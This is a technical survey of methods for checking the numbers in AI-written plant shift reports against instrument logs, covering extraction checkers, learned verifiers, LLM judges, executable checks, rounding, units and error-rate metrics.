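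It is safer to give the extractor only the report, the channel names and their units, and to withhold the log's readings. The extractor should also copy the words that support each field, so that a program can confirm they are in the report. A value of 64.9 would then fail because the sentence doesn't contain it, and "pump A" would fail because the sentence names only pump B. This test is weaker for pronouns, which is another reason to avoid them.

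Swapping pump names in correct reports directly measures how well the checker catches misattributed numbers. If the checker passes a swapped sentence, the stored record shows whether the extractor omitted the number or corrected the name.

### Channel names, spare sensors and time windows

A plant has the advantage of a complete list of channels, which most of these studies lacked. In *Map&Make*, Ahuja, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) had models turn basketball stories into tables without telling them which columns to use. In the best configuration, 62% of the cells exactly matched the reference, compared with 89% of the player and team names used as row headings. Some of the mismatched cells may have held the right value under a different heading. If the extractor has to choose from a fixed list, it can't invent a heading, and a program can reject any name that isn't on the list.

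Units narrow the choice further. In the pump log, a number in °C can only be a bearing temperature. The extractor should still copy the unit from the text instead of filling in the channel's usual one. Otherwise it records "6.2 kPa" as 6.2 bar, and the wrong unit passes the check.

Similar channel names, such as TI-101A and TI-101B for two thermometers, cause more trouble. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that the models it tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, repeatedly confused similar items, such as several dates in one document. Zeba and colleagues match each extracted fact to the source fact with the most similar meaning, so "heart attack" can match "myocardial infarction". But like word overlap, this method could easily match pump B's bearing to pump A's. The extractor can interpret everyday names such as "the standby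 pump", but the final comparison still has to use the exact channel.

When a plant has spare sensors, several channels may measure the same thing. Suppose three thermometers on one bearing read 70.6, 71.1 and 71.4 °C, and the report gives the bearing temperature as 71.4 °C. A checker that accepts any of the three will pass it, but if the control system uses the middle reading, the right value is 71.1 °C. Accepting all three also makes a coincidental match up to three times as likely. Plant staff have to decide which value counts as the bearing temperature and record that in the channel list, since the sentence doesn't contain this information.

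Time windows need the same kind of decision. "Pump A's bearing peaked at 71.4 °C during the morning shift" is true if the shift includes the 14:00 reading. If that reading belongs to the next shift, the morning shift's highest value in the example log is 68.0 °C, and the sentence is wrong. Luo and colleagues found similar faults in their own checker, which once compared a quarterly figure with full-year evidence. A record for a maximum, an average or a change should therefore include start and end times, and a rule should specify whether each end is included in the window. If the text gives only "recently" or "overnight" and the plant has no fixed definition, the checker should mark the number as unchecked instead of choosing a window that makes it correct.

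## Learned verifiers: models that judge the text against the data

An extraction-based checker can only check the kinds of statement that someone has written a rule for. A learned verifier is a model that reads the report and the log and judges directly which parts of the report are wrong. It can handle unexpected wording, but it's harder to predict when it will be wrong.

The idea predates current language models. In 2020, Zhao, Cohen and Webber trained a system to recognise dates, sums of money and other quantities in candidate summaries and check them against the source, so that better-supported summaries would rank higher (*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*).

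General measures of text similarity can't check a report's numbers against its data. *FinNuE* (2025) reports that BERTScore, a widely used similarity measure, gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that differ only in whether revenue increased by 2% or 20%.

### Labelling words beside retrieved facts

Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, built a verifier for generated basketball stories that marks individual words. It works in three steps:

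1. A rule-based program turns the game's statistics into plain sentences, such as "Patrick Patterson scored 14 points." It adds facts that follow from the data, such as the winning margin and the top scorer.
2. For each sentence of the story, a second program selects the facts closest to it in meaning. It represents every sentence as a list of numbers and picks the facts whose lists point in the most similar direction (the highest cosine similarity).
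3. RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, reads the selected facts beside the sentence and labels each word as correct or as one of six kinds of error.

The second step is needed because RoBERTa accepts only 512 tokens at a time, enough for about a tenth of the generated facts. In the paper's example, a story credits DeMarre Carroll with 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal. According to the selected facts, Carroll did not play, and Patterson had 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and no steals. The correct labels are a name error on "DeMarre Carroll" and one number error, presumably on the steal.

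Selecting facts by meaning would be risky for a plant log because it can easily confuse one pump with another. If only pump A's reading reaches the model, nothing in its input contradicts a report that gives 71.4 °C for pump B. Selecting every reading for the equipment named in the sentence would be safer. Current models can also read far more than 512 tokens, so a short shift log may need no selection.

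To train the classifier, Kasner, Mille and Dušek had 60 stories with human labels, and they created more examples by planting errors in journalists' stories about 3,395 games. Their program swapped players, teams and cities and changed days of the week. It replaced a number *n* with a random whole number from a normal distribution with mean *n* and standard deviation 3, and drew again if the result was negative or equal to *n*.

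The next table shows how much the source of the errors matters. The two rows with planted errors use the settings from the researchers' final system.

| Training data | Error recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors only | 17% | 64% |
| Human-labelled errors only | about 30–50% | about 30–50% |
| Both | 61% | 69% |

Planted errors helped a lot when added to real ones but worked poorly on their own. The planted set contained only wrong names and numbers, but these are also the most common real errors, so the lack of other error types can't explain a recall of 17%. It is more likely that the classifier may have learned to accept unsupported statements because journalists' stories contain many true statements that the data don't cover. The same cause was suggested earlier for Wiseman and colleagues' extractor.

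The classifier also flagged words more readily when the program altered a larger share of the names and numbers. Raising that share from 25% to 75% increased recall for the version with only planted errors from 17% to 31%, but lowered precision from 64% to 53%. A verifier trained on logs full of planted errors is therefore likely to flag too much in ordinary reports.

The planting method would also need changes for instrument data. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 3 is tiny for a flow of 412 m³/h but absurdly large for a pressure of 6.2 bar. Swapping existing readings, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

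A language model can plant errors too. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, instructs a model to change one number and keep everything else consistent. The model is also allowed to replace an exact date with a relative one, so the altered summary might still be true. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022) describes a similar problem with blanking out words and having a model refill them. When too few words were blanked out, the new text often stayed correct, and training on these supposed errors made the checker worse.

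### Hiding a number and predicting it

A different design hides the number being checked from the verifier. A program replaces the number with a blank, and the verifier fills the blank from the source. If the verifier's answer differs from the original number by more than rounding allows, the program flags the original.

*Just ClozE!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this method to check summaries of news articles, hiding names and noun phrases as well as numbers. One summary said that the cricket coach Peter Moores "talks to the adelaide oval". With the last three words hidden, the model filled in "the news media", which the article supports. The answer shows where the error is and how to correct it. The method took about 96% less time than earlier checkers that wrote a question about each fact and then answered it.

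Li and colleagues gave partial credit when the answer and the original shared some words. That makes sense for names but not for readings, since 71.4 and 71.9 share most of their digits but are different temperatures. *NGU_Research at CheckThat2025* (Abdallah, Fekry and El-Beltagy, 2025) describes an earlier system by Bera and colleagues for AI-written financial summaries, which hides only the numbers and predicts them from the most relevant parts of the report.

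The pump report with its numbers hidden reads: "At 14:00 pump B's bearing stood at ___ °C, up ___ °C in an hour, with vibration at ___ mm/s. Combined flow was ___ m³/h." A model that reads the log correctly fills in 64.9, 0.8, "no reading" and 810, so the program flags the three wrong numbers and passes the right one. The prompt, like a report template, has to allow "no reading" as an answer.

The result also depends on how many numbers the program hides at once. If it hides 71.4 but leaves "up 3.4 °C in an hour", the model may use that figure to fill in 71.4, since only pump A warmed by 3.4 °C, and so confirm the error. Hiding every measurement in the passage removes that clue. Some blanks have several right answers. "Pump A's bearing was above ___ °C" is true for any value below 71.4, so a program that accepts only one answer would flag many correct statements.

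The best measurements of how well models fill such blanks come from *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which hid numbers in US companies' annual reports and asked models to recover them from the tables and nearby text. To avoid ambiguous blanks, it told the model whether to give a percentage or an amount. The table shows the share of 300 numbers that each model recovered. Financial experts had judged that all 300 could be worked out from the context.

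| Kind of number | Count | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one table cell | 212 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Calculated from one metric, such as a yearly change | 58 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| Calculated from two metrics | 22 | 95.5% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Calculated from three or more | 8 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 300 | 95.0% | 93.0% | 89.7% |

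Zhang and colleagues tested how well models read tables, not how well they detect errors. But the original numbers came from published reports and were presumably right, so each failure corresponds to a false alarm. A checker based on Claude Sonnet 4 would have flagged about 7% of correct numbers. If 50 of 1,000 numbers were wrong and it caught them all, it would also raise about 67 false alarms, giving a precision of 43%. These models date from 2025, and current ones should do better.

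The study doesn't measure error recall. The method misses a wrong number only when the model's answer matches it, which should be uncommon unless the verifier and the writer misread the data in the same way.

The rule for comparing answers can also hide errors. Zhang and colleagues infer each number's resolution from its last non-zero digit, then round both numbers to the coarser resolution. A flow reported as 400 m³/h then has a resolution of 100, so a true flow of 440 m³/h would match it. For instruments, the resolution should come from the channel list.

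### Asking a language model to find the errors

The simplest verifier to set up is a language model that is given the data and the text and prompted to find the mistakes. *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes a system of this kind for summaries of epidemic projections. Before each bullet point, the writing model must list the table rows it is using, their values and any arithmetic. A second model then checks every number in the summary. It accepts rounding, such as 5% for 4.8%, and simple calculations, such as 208,683 − 130,196 = 78,487.

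The verifier checks the text against the source table, a set of reference findings and the writing model's own notes. Including the notes is a weakness if a match there is enough for a number to pass, because a model that misreads a row will probably copy the same wrong value into both its notes and its summary. The notes can help trace where a number came from, but only the table can confirm that it is correct.

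Yang and colleagues studied the design in more detail, using questions about tables. They counted two kinds of error: citing a value that doesn't match the table (including by mixing up rows or columns) and leaving out values needed for the answer. The next table gives the results on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Model | Responses with a table error | Correct final answers |
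|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 57.8% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 38.0% | 59.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% | 55.7% |

These rates don't carry over to finished reports because they include omissions and, for models that write out their reasoning, mistakes in that reasoning. About 47% of Qwen3-8B's responses with a table error still ended in the right answer. The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of the same model with extra training on table questions, is more informative. The training raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 76% but did not reduce table errors. Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0%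 to 12.5%.

To find these errors, Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. It missed some of them because it accepted the response's reading of the table. In one case, the question was which country had won the most silver medals. The response gave the Soviet Union 7 silvers, but it had won 3 silvers and 7 golds. The judge checked all ten countries and marked every figure correct, including the 7. When the researchers also gave it the correct answer, Sweden, it checked the columns again and found the mistake.

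They therefore gave the judge the correct answer throughout. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the judgements and rated 92.67% correct on average. The paper illustrates how the judge was misled without the answer but doesn't report how often it missed errors. Supplying the answer also helps little when a response misreads the table but still reaches the right conclusion, so the judge may have missed more errors of that kind.

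A shift report has no reference answer, so a verifier in a plant would have to check it without one, which is the harder condition. It would also have to catch the same kind of mistake, where the report takes a real value from the right table but attributes it to the wrong column.

### A small critic and its F1 score

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was expensive to run on every response, so Yang and colleagues trained a smaller verifier, which they call a critic. Given a table, a question and a passage of a response, the critic predicts whether the passage contains a table error. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 passages that Claude had labelled. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,712 more, rewarding the critic when its verdict matched the label.

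Their test set had 3,600 passages, half with errors and half without. The critic's F1 score was 78.2%, compared with 69.5% for the same model before training. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Low precision or low recall pulls F1 down, but F1 doesn't show which of the two is low. The paper doesn't report recall separately. On a test set that is half errors, a verifier that flags every passage has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The untrained model's F1 is 69.5%, only 2.8 points higher.

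If 78.2% is a single score on the whole test set, recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 100%. The table shows the implications of different recall values. The last column applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to text in which 5% of passages contain an error.

| Error recall | Precision on the test set | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% of passages have errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 56% | 9% |
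| 90% | 69% | 40% | 11% |
| 78% | 78% | 22% | 16% |
| 70% | 89% | 9% | 29% |
| 65% | 98% | 1% | 73% |

All five rows have the same F1, but they describe very different tools. At the recall in the top row, staff would waste ten checks for every real error they found. At the recall in the bottom row, most flags would be right, but a third of the errors would reach the reader. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also produced the labels, so the score measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

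In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had models rewrite each passage the critic rejected until the critic accepted it, with up to eight attempts. On WikiTableQuestions, the share of responses with errors fell from 14.0% to 10.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.5% to 36.9% for Llama 4 Scout. Most of the errors remained, either because the critic had accepted them or because the rewrites contained new ones.

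Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the critic on planted errors. They swapped a value with another from the same column or row, deleted the row it came from, or removed an entry from a list in the response. They kept a case only if Qwen3-8B gave a different final answer when rerun. The trained critic did better than the untrained model on responses that came from the same model as its training examples or concerned the same dataset. It did worse on financial questions and on Llama 4 Scout's responses. They suggest that it had learned peculiarities of the planted errors. Training on realistic-looking errors, such as values swapped within a row or column, therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will work on another model's reports.

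### Models that flagged nearly every clean statement

The critic study's F1 scores don't show false alarms separately, but *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) measured them directly. The benchmark gave language models a large US company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement and asked whether the figures were consistent. The main test had 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with one altered figure. The prompt included a checklist of sums to verify.

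| Verifier | Error recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 66% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 74% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Rule-based program | 52% | 0% | 68% |

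Seven of the 14 models flagged all 43 clean statements, and two more flagged 41 of them. Flagging every statement gives an F1 of 74%, which is higher than the score of the rule-based program that never raised a false alarm, so ranking verifiers by F1 would put a useless one above that program.

The models' arithmetic was mostly right. One item on the checklist was whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets, but the statements in the test left out other current assets. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added the items shown to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with the stated total of $35.0 billion. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real differences that did not indicate an error.

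The prompt is therefore part of the cause. The same thing happened with the rule-based program when Panda extended it from 15 relationships to 30, including some that depend on missing items. It caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Panda also wrote a prompt that warns about missing items but didn't test it across the models. One model, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged everything under two other prompts, so the checklist may not be the whole explanation.

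Panda tested whether statements agree with one another, whereas a report check compares text with data, but the same mistake could still occur in a plant. If a verifier's prompt includes the rule that the flow into a tank must equal the flow out, and the log omits a bypass line, the verifier will keep flagging correct readings as errors.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs a correction. The program that altered the figures did not round them, so a statement in whole millions might contain $534.66 million, and some of the model's explanations mentioned the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the others, recall fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of 62 errors, still with no false alarms. Qwen3 235B's recall fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's didn't change. A plant that inserts errors into its own logs to test a verifier needs to round them to each instrument's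 resolution, or the test will measure how well the verifier spots strange formatting.

There were no false alarms on the 43 clean statements, but with so few statements the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%, the upper end of Panda's 95% interval. If 5% of a plant's reports contained an error, a verifier with 79% recall and an 8.2% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 34%.

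### Whether the advantages outweigh the risks

The best reason to use a learned verifier is that reports describe the same reading in many ways. A pressure can "slip", "ease off" or sit "a touch under six bar", and a model that can interpret these phrases doesn't need a rule for each. It can also check the words around a number. If a pump's flow was 415 m³/h and is now 412, the sentence "Pump A's flow rose to 412 m³/h" has the right value but the wrong verb. A learned verifier can detect this error, which a checker that looks only at the value will miss.

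But a language model used as an extractor can interpret the same phrases and leave the comparison to ordinary code. If the record includes the direction of change, that code will also catch a wrong "rose". A learned verifier has the clearest advantage on statements that nobody thought to include in the record format. However, it doesn't automatically use context. The classifier by Kasner, Mille and Dušek read one sentence at a time. It caught about half of the wrong words in the shared task but none of the context errors. They suggested adding the surrounding sentences, partly to resolve pronouns such as "he".

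However, the verifier may accept a wrong number because the text states it, as happened in the medal example. The most direct remedy is to hide the report's numbers from the verifier so that they can't influence its answer. The wording can still mislead it, for instance if the report calls a falling flow a rise. If the verifier needs to see the whole sentence, it can first copy out the log entry for each number, with its channel and time, and a program can check that the entry exists. In the medal example, a program would have found no entry giving the Soviet Union 7 silvers. These remedies are inferred from how the error arose, and none of the studies here measured how many errors they would prevent.

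The verifier may also misread the data in the same way as the writer. One of the hidden numbers in the study by Zhang and colleagues was a $20.2 million investment in a shopping centre. The correct calculation subtracts the mortgage debt from the $62.1 million price and takes 90% of the rest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from different developers, both ignored the debt and answered $55.9 million. If either had written that figure in a report, the other would have confirmed it, and both would have flagged the correct figure as an error.

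The same study has broader evidence that models make the same mistakes. Before the main test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether 1,124 hidden numbers could be worked out from the context. The published counts imply that a single model disagreed with the human experts about 8% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all three models would have been wrong together on about one number, but they were wrong together on 12. Some of those cases were probably hard, and the experts may have been wrong about a few, but agreement between three models is clearly weaker evidence than it appears.

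Using a verifier from another developer should still help, since the three models disagreed with one another on 210 of those numbers. Presenting the data differently may also help, for example with one labelled reading per line instead of a wide table. Having the writer check itself within the same response is less useful. In one example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B counted 19 rows in a 20-row table, went back over them several times and missed the same row each time.

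False alarms are a practical problem because their rate can change without warning. In the financial-statement test, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged no clean statements, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them. Panda ran the newer model through a different interface with default reasoning settings, so the model may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, an upgrade could leave a plant with a verifier that flags every report, and testing only recall would not reveal the problem.

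False alarms are much easier to measure than missed errors because correct numbers are plentiful. If a verifier passes 299 independent correct numbers without a flag, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for recall. A plant can keep a set of reports that staff have checked by hand and rerun the verifier on it whenever the model, the prompt or the log format changes. The set should include shifts with missing readings, spare sensors and unusual but real values, because correct numbers are most likely to look wrong there.

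## Checking calculated numbers, rounding, units and comparisons

Many statements in a shift report can't be checked against a single record. For example, the pump log doesn't contain the combined flow of 810 m³/h, a shift's average temperature or a remark that the pressure held steady. Such statements are normal in descriptions of measurements. Every human-written caption that Zhou and colleagues scanned contained at least one statistical or trend term. To check such a statement, a program has to calculate the true value from several readings, which requires selecting the right readings and the right calculation.

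### Searching for arithmetic that fits

One shortcut is to try different calculations until one gives the stated number. On the FinanceBench answers, accepting any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers on the page cut error recall from 57.4% to 0.4%. Those pages held dozens of unrelated numbers, but the shortcut also fails on a single channel.

A bearing with hourly readings has 24 values a day, which form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs.

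| Calculation | Results from 24 readings |
|---|---|
| Sum of two readings | 276 |
| Difference between two readings, ignoring the sign | 276 |
| Ratio of two readings, either way round | 552 |
| Average over two or more consecutive hours | 276 |
| Average over any two or more readings | 16,777,191 |

Suppose the 24 hourly readings are spread evenly between 66.0 and 72.0 °C. The change between two readings can then have 61 sizes, from 0.0 to 6.0 °C. The probability that any two given temperatures both occur among the readings is about 10%, and 61 − *k* pairs of temperatures are *k* tenths of a degree apart, so the chance that no two readings differ by *k* tenths is roughly 0.9⁶¹⁻ᵏ. Adding this up over all sizes gives about 9 that never occur, so differences alone cover about 52. The missing sizes are mostly near 6.0 °C. If a model invents "up 2.3 °C since noon", the search will find two readings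 that far apart about 98% of the time.

A calculation that gives a correct number isn't necessarily how the number was produced. In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) listed every two-number equation that gave the right answer for questions with numeric answers. They found an average of 8.2 per question, with a median of 3. One question asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The right calculation is 40 − 36, but 41 − 37 and 10 − 6 also give 4.

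### Choosing the calculation first

A sound check works in the opposite order and looks at the stated number last:

1. Read the operation from the words, for example a sum for "combined".
2. Take the channels and times from the sentence and its context, using the plant's own definitions where the wording is loose.
3. Fetch those readings, and give no verdict if any are missing.
4. Do the calculation and convert the result to the unit in the text.
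5. Round the result to the resolution of the stated number and compare the two.

Saving the calculation also helps, because an engineer who doubts a flag can see which cells the calculation used. For *HiTab* (2021), a collection of tables and sentences about them, annotators stored a spreadsheet formula with each calculated number, such as G23−G24 for "10 points higher".

Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, measured the effect of letting the stated number influence the choice of calculation. Their program, AggChecker, turns each numeric claim in an article into a database query and accepts the claim if the result rounds to the stated value. The number of possible queries can be huge, with more than a trillion for one survey of software developers, so AggChecker ranks them by how well the words of the claim match the database. It then favours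 queries that return the stated number, because most published claims are true.

The test covered 392 claims from 53 articles, and about 12% of the claims were wrong.

| Information used to choose the query | Right query ranked first | Error recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 10.7% | 93.8% | 13.3% |
| Words and the stated number | 53.1% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| Also the kinds of query common in the article | 58.4% | 70.8% | 36.2% |

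The high recall in the top row means little, because that version flagged about 340 of the 392 claims. Using the stated number made AggChecker much better at finding the right query, but recall fell from 45 to 34 of what appear to be 48 errors. Presumably, some wrong queries happened to return the same incorrect numbers that the claims stated.

A plant can probably avoid this loss. Its reports use a small vocabulary and a fixed list of channels, and current language models interpret sentences far better than keyword matching did in 2018. If the wording still fits two calculations, the checker should mark the number as unchecked, as it would with a vague time window.

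### A small program for each statement

Nobody can list in advance every calculation a report might contain, so in executable verification a language model writes a short function to check each statement, and the function runs on the data. The code does the arithmetic instead of the model, and anyone can read it afterwards.

*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on statements with words such as "all", "most" and "no". GPT-5.5 generated 100 tables with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns each. Four open models then wrote 20 statements per table, and each model wrote Python functions to check its own statements. When writing the functions, the models saw the column headings but not the values, so they couldn't fit the code to the data.

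One statement was that most patients older than 60 had cholesterol above 200. The function found six patients older than 60, only three of whom had cholesterol above 200, so it rejected the statement.

The researchers checked 2,400 statements by hand, 600 from each model, and agreed with 91.2% of the functions' verdicts. The functions rejected 172 true statements and approved 39 false ones. The published percentages also allow a breakdown by model:

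| Model | False statements | Error recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262 | 88% | 27% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 148 | 97% | 10% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 46 | 96% | 4% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 95% | 2% | 59% |
| All four | 477 | 92% | 9% | 72% |

The smallest model accounts for 32 of the 39 wrong approvals. GPT-OSS 120B raised the fewest false alarms but had the lowest precision, because it made so few errors for the functions to find. Its recall is also uncertain because it is based on only 21 false statements. The models checked different statements, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. A table of 15 rows is also much simpler than a plant log.

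The failures that Eida and colleagues describe mostly led to the rejection of true statements. For example, one function treated "most" as "all", so a single employee with a rating of 3.8 was enough to reject "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher." Wrong approvals are worse for a plant, and the paper doesn't explain how the 39 arose. One likely way is easy to show with the statement "Pump A's bearing stayed below 70 °C", which is false because the bearing reached 71.4 °C:

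```python
rows = log[log["channel"] == "Pump A bearing"]
too_hot = rows[rows["value"] >= 70]
verdict = too_hot.empty   # True if no reading breaks the claim
```

This channel's name in the log is "Pump A bearing temperature", so the filter finds no rows. With no rows, there are no violations, and the statement passes the check. The prompt for Llama 3.1 8B prescribed the same pattern for "if" statements and included an instruction to convert unreadable entries to missing values. If a doubtful reading appears in a log as "71.4*", that conversion removes the reading that contradicts the claim.

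Each function should return the readings it used, and a separate program should check that the number of readings is right, such as 24 for a full day.

Changing the data is a stronger test because it can expose a calculation that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. Pasupat and Liang (2016) studied such calculations in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*. One question asked where the last first-place finish in a table occurred. A calculation returned the venue with the longest time, which happened to be the correct answer, Thailand. The researchers altered the tables, had people answer the questions again, and ruled out 92.1% of these calculations because their answers differed from the people's.

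A plant can often skip the human answers because the expected effect of each change is already known. If a program sets pump A's bearing to 75 °C in a copy of the log, the function above should reject the statement, but it still approves it, which exposes the fault. Changing pump B's readings should have no effect.

Newer models still write faulty checks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task. GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones, and all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than accepting valid ones. In the records the researchers examined, 88 to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. The models had often tested their programs, but with examples that shared the same mistaken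 assumption. Judging an agent's work is harder than subtracting two readings, so these rates don't apply to shift reports. A model could still test a shift-report check with examples that share its mistake, so the plant should supply the test cases itself.

Another safeguard is to show the calculation to a person. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a system that reports the exact database queries behind each verdict. The system correctly judged 94.3% of the statements in a standard test. In a small study by Jo and colleagues, eight people checked claims roughly six times as fast when they could choose from AggChecker's suggested queries as when they wrote their own.

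### Rounding to the last stated digit

The half-unit rule described earlier for lookups also works for calculated values. If *x* is the true value, *s* the stated one and *u* the size of one unit in its last digit, the number passes when

|*x* − *s*| ≤ *u*/2.

A fixed percentage gives very different results:

| Stated value | True values that pass by rounding | True values within 1% |
|---|---|---|
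| 71.4 °C | 71.35 to 71.45 | 70.69 to 72.11 |
| 0.05 mm/s | 0.045 to 0.055 | 0.0495 to 0.0505 |

The 1% tolerance is too loose at 71.4 °C and too strict at 0.05 mm/s. On an instrument that reads to a tenth of a degree, it accepts 15 different readings, from 70.7 to 72.1 °C, while the rounding rule accepts only one. A true value of 0.053 mm/s correctly rounds to 0.05, but the two differ by 6%, so the tolerance check flags a correct report.

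Panda measured how the tolerance affects the share of errors caught, using the rule-based program for financial statements and errors of mostly 0.5 to 20%. The program caught 52.8% of the errors with a tolerance of 0.01%, 38.6% with 1% and 21.5% with 5%. It raised no false alarms at any setting, so the looser tolerances brought no benefit. But the clean figures in that test agreed exactly, and a check on rounded text must allow for the rounding implied by the digits shown.

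A checker needs a rule for values that fall exactly halfway between two rounded results. Pump B's bearing temperature readings were 64.1 and 64.9 °C, which average 64.5 °C. Many people would round this to 65, but NIST, the US standards institute, has traditionally rounded ties to the even digit, which gives 64 (NIST, 2019). Both methods are common, so a checker should accept either result unless the plant prescribes one method.

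NIST also advises against rounding intermediate results. Suppose the plant's database stores 68.04 and 71.36 °C but sends the model 68.0 and 71.4. The model correctly subtracts and writes 3.4 °C, but the stored values differ by 3.32 °C, which rounds to 3.3. A checker that uses the stored values would flag the model's correct subtraction as an error. The checker should use the values the model received, and the plant should send unrounded values if a tenth of a degree matters.

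### Units and percentages

Measurements should also be converted to new units before they are rounded. In an example from NIST, a pressure of 11.8 atmospheres is 1,195,635 pascals, which a writer would give as 1.20 MPa. A US rule for engine testing, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Units of measure and overview of calculations*, requires the same order. Pump B's 5.8 bar is 84 psi, but someone who rounds it to 6 bar first will get 87 psi.

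| Statement about 14:00 | Calculation from the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A's pressure was 620 kPa. | 6.2 × 100 = 620 kPa | Pass |
| Pump A's pressure was 62 kPa. | 620 kPa | Fail |
| Pump A supplied 50.9% of the flow. | 412 / 810 = 0.5086 | Pass |
| Pump A supplied 0.509% of the flow. | 50.9% | Fail |
| Pump A's bearing had warmed by 6.1 °F in an hour. | 3.4 × 1.8 = 6.12 °F | Pass |
| Pump A's bearing had warmed by 38.1 °F in an hour. | 6.1 °F | Fail |

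Converting 3.4 °C to 38.1 °F is correct only for a temperature reading, which is multiplied by 1.8 and then increased by 32. A temperature change needs only the multiplication, so the program must handle readings and changes separately.

A checker should treat "%" as a unit that divides the number by 100. If it ignores the sign and accepts either 50.9 or 0.509, it would miss the error in "0.509%". It should also distinguish changes in percentage points from relative changes. Pump A's share of the flow fell from 51.2% to 50.9%, a drop of 0.3 percentage points, or 0.6% relative to its earlier share.

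Some percentages are invalid even when the division is right. Pump A's bearing went from 68.0 to 71.4 °C, a rise of 5% in Celsius but 4% in Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zero points. A checker should therefore reject a percentage change in temperature. Pressure has a similar problem, since many gauges read zero at atmospheric pressure. The engine-testing rule requires absolute pressure for any multiplication or division. If the pump log holds gauge readings, pump A's pressure is 6.9% higher than pump B's in gauge pressure but 5.9% higher in absolute pressure.

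### Highest, exceeded and steady

A comparison may contain no number to look up, and in a 2021 test on basketball stories every checker missed errors of this kind. The method is still to turn the comparison into a calculation and run it.

To check a claim that a value was the "highest", a program needs every reading from the period and group that the sentence covers. If the logger was off for two hours, the program can confirm only the highest recorded value. "Exceeded" means strictly greater than, and the program should compare the unrounded reading with the limit. If the alarm limit is 65 °C and pump B's bearing was at 64.9 °C, a report can correctly give the temperature as "about 65 °C", but not say that the bearing reached its limit.

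Trend words such as "increases" are harder to check because they don't specify the size of the change. *Truth-Conditional Captioning of Time Series Data* (2021) represents them as small logical tests, so "increases at the beginning" becomes "there is a part of the series that increases and lies at the beginning". Someone still has to define how large an increase must be to count and where the beginning ends.

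Ordinary usage doesn't settle how steep a change a word describes. In *SlopeSeeker*, Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) asked 80 people to match 41 words, from "tanking" to "booming", to 13 arrows of different steepness. Each arrow was matched with between 16 and 29 different words. A line's steepness also depends on how the chart is drawn, so these results can't be converted into degrees per hour.

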